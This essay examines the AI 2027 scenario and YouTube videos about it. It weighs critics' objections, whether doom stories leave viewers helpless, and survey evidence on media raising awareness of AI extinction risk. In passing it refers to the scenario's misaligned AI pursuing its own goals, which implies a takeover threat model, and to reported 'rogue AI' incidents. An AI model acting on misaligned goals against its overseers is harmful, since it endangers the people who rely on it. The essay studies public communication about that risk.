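AI 2027 was meant for a large audience from the start. Lifland, a co-author, told AXRP that scenarios are good for reaching one, partly because people are more likely to read a story to the end. A concrete story also lets critics point to an event and say it would not happen. Kokotajlo, another co-author, wanted "to sort of wake up the world". AI companies' leaders say they are trying to build superintelligence within a few years, which outsiders easily dismiss as marketing. Kokotajlo thinks many researchers inside the companies believe it, and he wanted the public to see what those researchers expect.

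The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the critic in the BBC film, approves of this aim. He calls the scenario "extremely unlikely to happen soon" but likes its vividness because it makes people think about regulation and treaties. He objects to treating the story as a likely outcome. He also told the BBC that AI poses more serious problems than an existential threat, such as its effect on jobs.

AI 2027's authors would accept part of Marcus's criticism. Lifland recalls that they gave the specific goals they wrote for their misaligned AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They tried to follow what they thought most likely on the larger questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, and Marcus's real disagreement with them is over those questions.

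Marcus and other critics also complain that AI 2027 never explains how its AIs make such large leaps in intelligence. The written scenario does offer an explanation, though someone could reject it. It estimates how much each model speeds up research and supports those estimates with separate forecasts. The complaint would be fair against a short retelling that left this reasoning out.

Their comparison with driverless cars is harder to answer. Ten years ago, people expected these cars to fill the streets, but they are only starting to make a small difference in some cities. Douthat raised a similar doubt about robots. He argued that even a superintelligence with the designs would need land and supply chains that humans control, and he would bet on five to ten years before there were lots of robot factories. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected the factories to be built substantially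 faster, because governments afraid of falling behind China would remove the red tape. His answer assumes that superintelligence already exists, so it doesn't address the doubt raised by driverless cars about whether superintelligence will arrive on schedule.

Novella finds the scenario unlikely as a whole, but its elements individually plausible. He agrees that companies and countries will rush ahead to beat their rivals, and thinks effective regulation looks unlikely. Most of the criticism he had seen concerned the dates, which he considers a small point: "OK – add 20 years to the scenario. Does that make you feel much better?" He also disagrees with critics who, according to the BBC film, think AI is mostly hype, a view that was easier to hold in August 2025 than it is now.

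### Do frightening videos leave people helpless?

No one has published a collection of viewers' reactions to the Species video, so the evidence here comes from other films and from people who work on AI risk. Commenters on the 80,000 Hours film complained of fear-mongering, and some found it too speculative, although 97.3% of its YouTube ratings were likes. One viewer described feeling dread and helplessness, and asked for later videos to suggest practical steps. Another had been avoiding AI 2027 to protect their mental health and found that the presenter's manner helped them through it.

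*extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such stories might fail because people are moved to act by stories that give them someone to rescue and a part to play. A story in which everyone dies offers neither, so people feel powerless. The essay does not oppose work on extinction risk, and it praises ControlAI, a British campaign group whose team of three persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly.

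Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research, has found the opposite about first sentences. At an event for online creators in Berkeley, covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said that technical terms mean nothing to people outside the field. He had practised on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, and found that "I think we might all die" made them ask for more. The two views are compatible, because a sentence can get people's attention without telling them what to do next. ControlAI had a specific request for each parliamentarian, but most YouTube videos don't make one of their viewers.

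AI 2027 does show ways for people to act. In its slowdown ending, a whistleblower, outside researchers and a divided committee change what happens. Its authors have also published advice on how readers can respond. A video that stopped at the race ending and linked to nothing would be much more open to the essay's criticism. But adding a request is hard too. 80,000 Hours wants viewers to act on what they have learned, but admits it isn't sure what to ask of them.

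A more serious charge is that such material encourages violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home, industry figures including OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed inflammatory talk from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence wiping out humanity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported no connection with AI 2027 or any video about it.

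### Can media change minds about AI risk?

The Existential Risk Observatory has tested whether media items raise awareness of AI as an extinction risk, though not with the Species video. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Otto, 2023) summarises its survey of 500 American and Dutch adults, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each person read or watched one of ten items, including newspaper articles, a CNN report and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Before and after, they listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The Observatory counted someone's awareness as increased if they moved AI up the list or added it.

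By that measure, awareness increased in an average of 40% of participants, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos worked better than articles. In April 2023, the Observatory's follow-up study tested seven more items on 350 Americans, with results ranging from about 30% for Fox News to 52% for *The Economist*.

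These numbers probably overstate the effect. There was no control group, and people who have just watched something about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked about extinction again. The scoring also counts only increases in worry, as Vasco Grilo pointed out in a comment on the first survey, so a participant who became less worried would be recorded as "no effect". Another commenter, Peter Wildeford, warned that Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and educated. The Observatory did not check how long the change lasted, although Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

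Even an accurate figure would not apply to the Species video. The survey participants had agreed to watch or read what they were given, while Species viewers chose the video and, if it was typical of the channel, watched about a third of it. Some of these viewers must have been worried about AI already, so their views had less room to change. Participants also trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels, and items from trusted outlets generally had larger effects. Longer videos did slightly better than shorter ones, which might suggest a larger effect for Species, but the Observatory found only a weak relationship with a large outlier.

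Changing someone's answer in a survey is also much easier than getting them to act. In the best-known example of action, a video by Siliconversations, another YouTube channel about AI risk, reportedly led to about 2,000 emails to elected representatives from 80,000 views, or one email for every 40 views. At the same rate, the 2.86 million views that the Species video had by late August would have produced more than 70,000 emails, but there is no report of anywhere near that many. The comparison mostly shows the effect of asking viewers to act. A video made to get people to write to their representatives should generate far more emails than one that tells a story, even if the story is more persuasive.

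### Could a national survey detect the effect?

Public awareness of the risk has grown. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share of Americans who mentioned AI, without prompting, when asked to name three possible causes of human extinction. The share was 7% in December 2022, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Species video came out during the rise from 15% to 24%, but other AI developments in those 20 months could also have contributed. The Observatory tentatively attributes the latest increase to faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents involving rogue AI, which the media covered heavily.

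The video reached too few people to show up in these figures anyway. Even if each of its 2.86 million views came from a different American adult, and the video raised awareness in 40% of those viewers, awareness among the roughly 270 million American adults would have risen by only about 0.4 percentage points. With samples of 300 people, the margin of error on a result of 24% is about five points. Unless viewers persuaded many other people, the true effect must have been even smaller, because many views surely came from outside the United States.

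Surveys differ on whether public concern about AI is rising or falling. According to the LessWrong essay, a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. This could be consistent with the Observatory's increase, since more people could think of AI when asked about extinction while fewer say they are worried about losing control of it. But anyone who credits AI risk videos with that increase would also have to explain why they did not prevent the decrease Seismic found.

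Better evidence would have to come from viewers. Researchers could show the video to a randomly chosen group, show another group something unrelated of the same length, and question both again some months later. It would be easier for Spartz and the AI Futures Project to check their traffic data. The video's description contains at least one link, and YouTube lets creators see how many people click on links, so Spartz may be able to say how many viewers went on to look for more. If the link leads to the scenario, the AI Futures Project could also check how many visitors to its website came from YouTube in June 2025, before the 80,000 Hours film came out.
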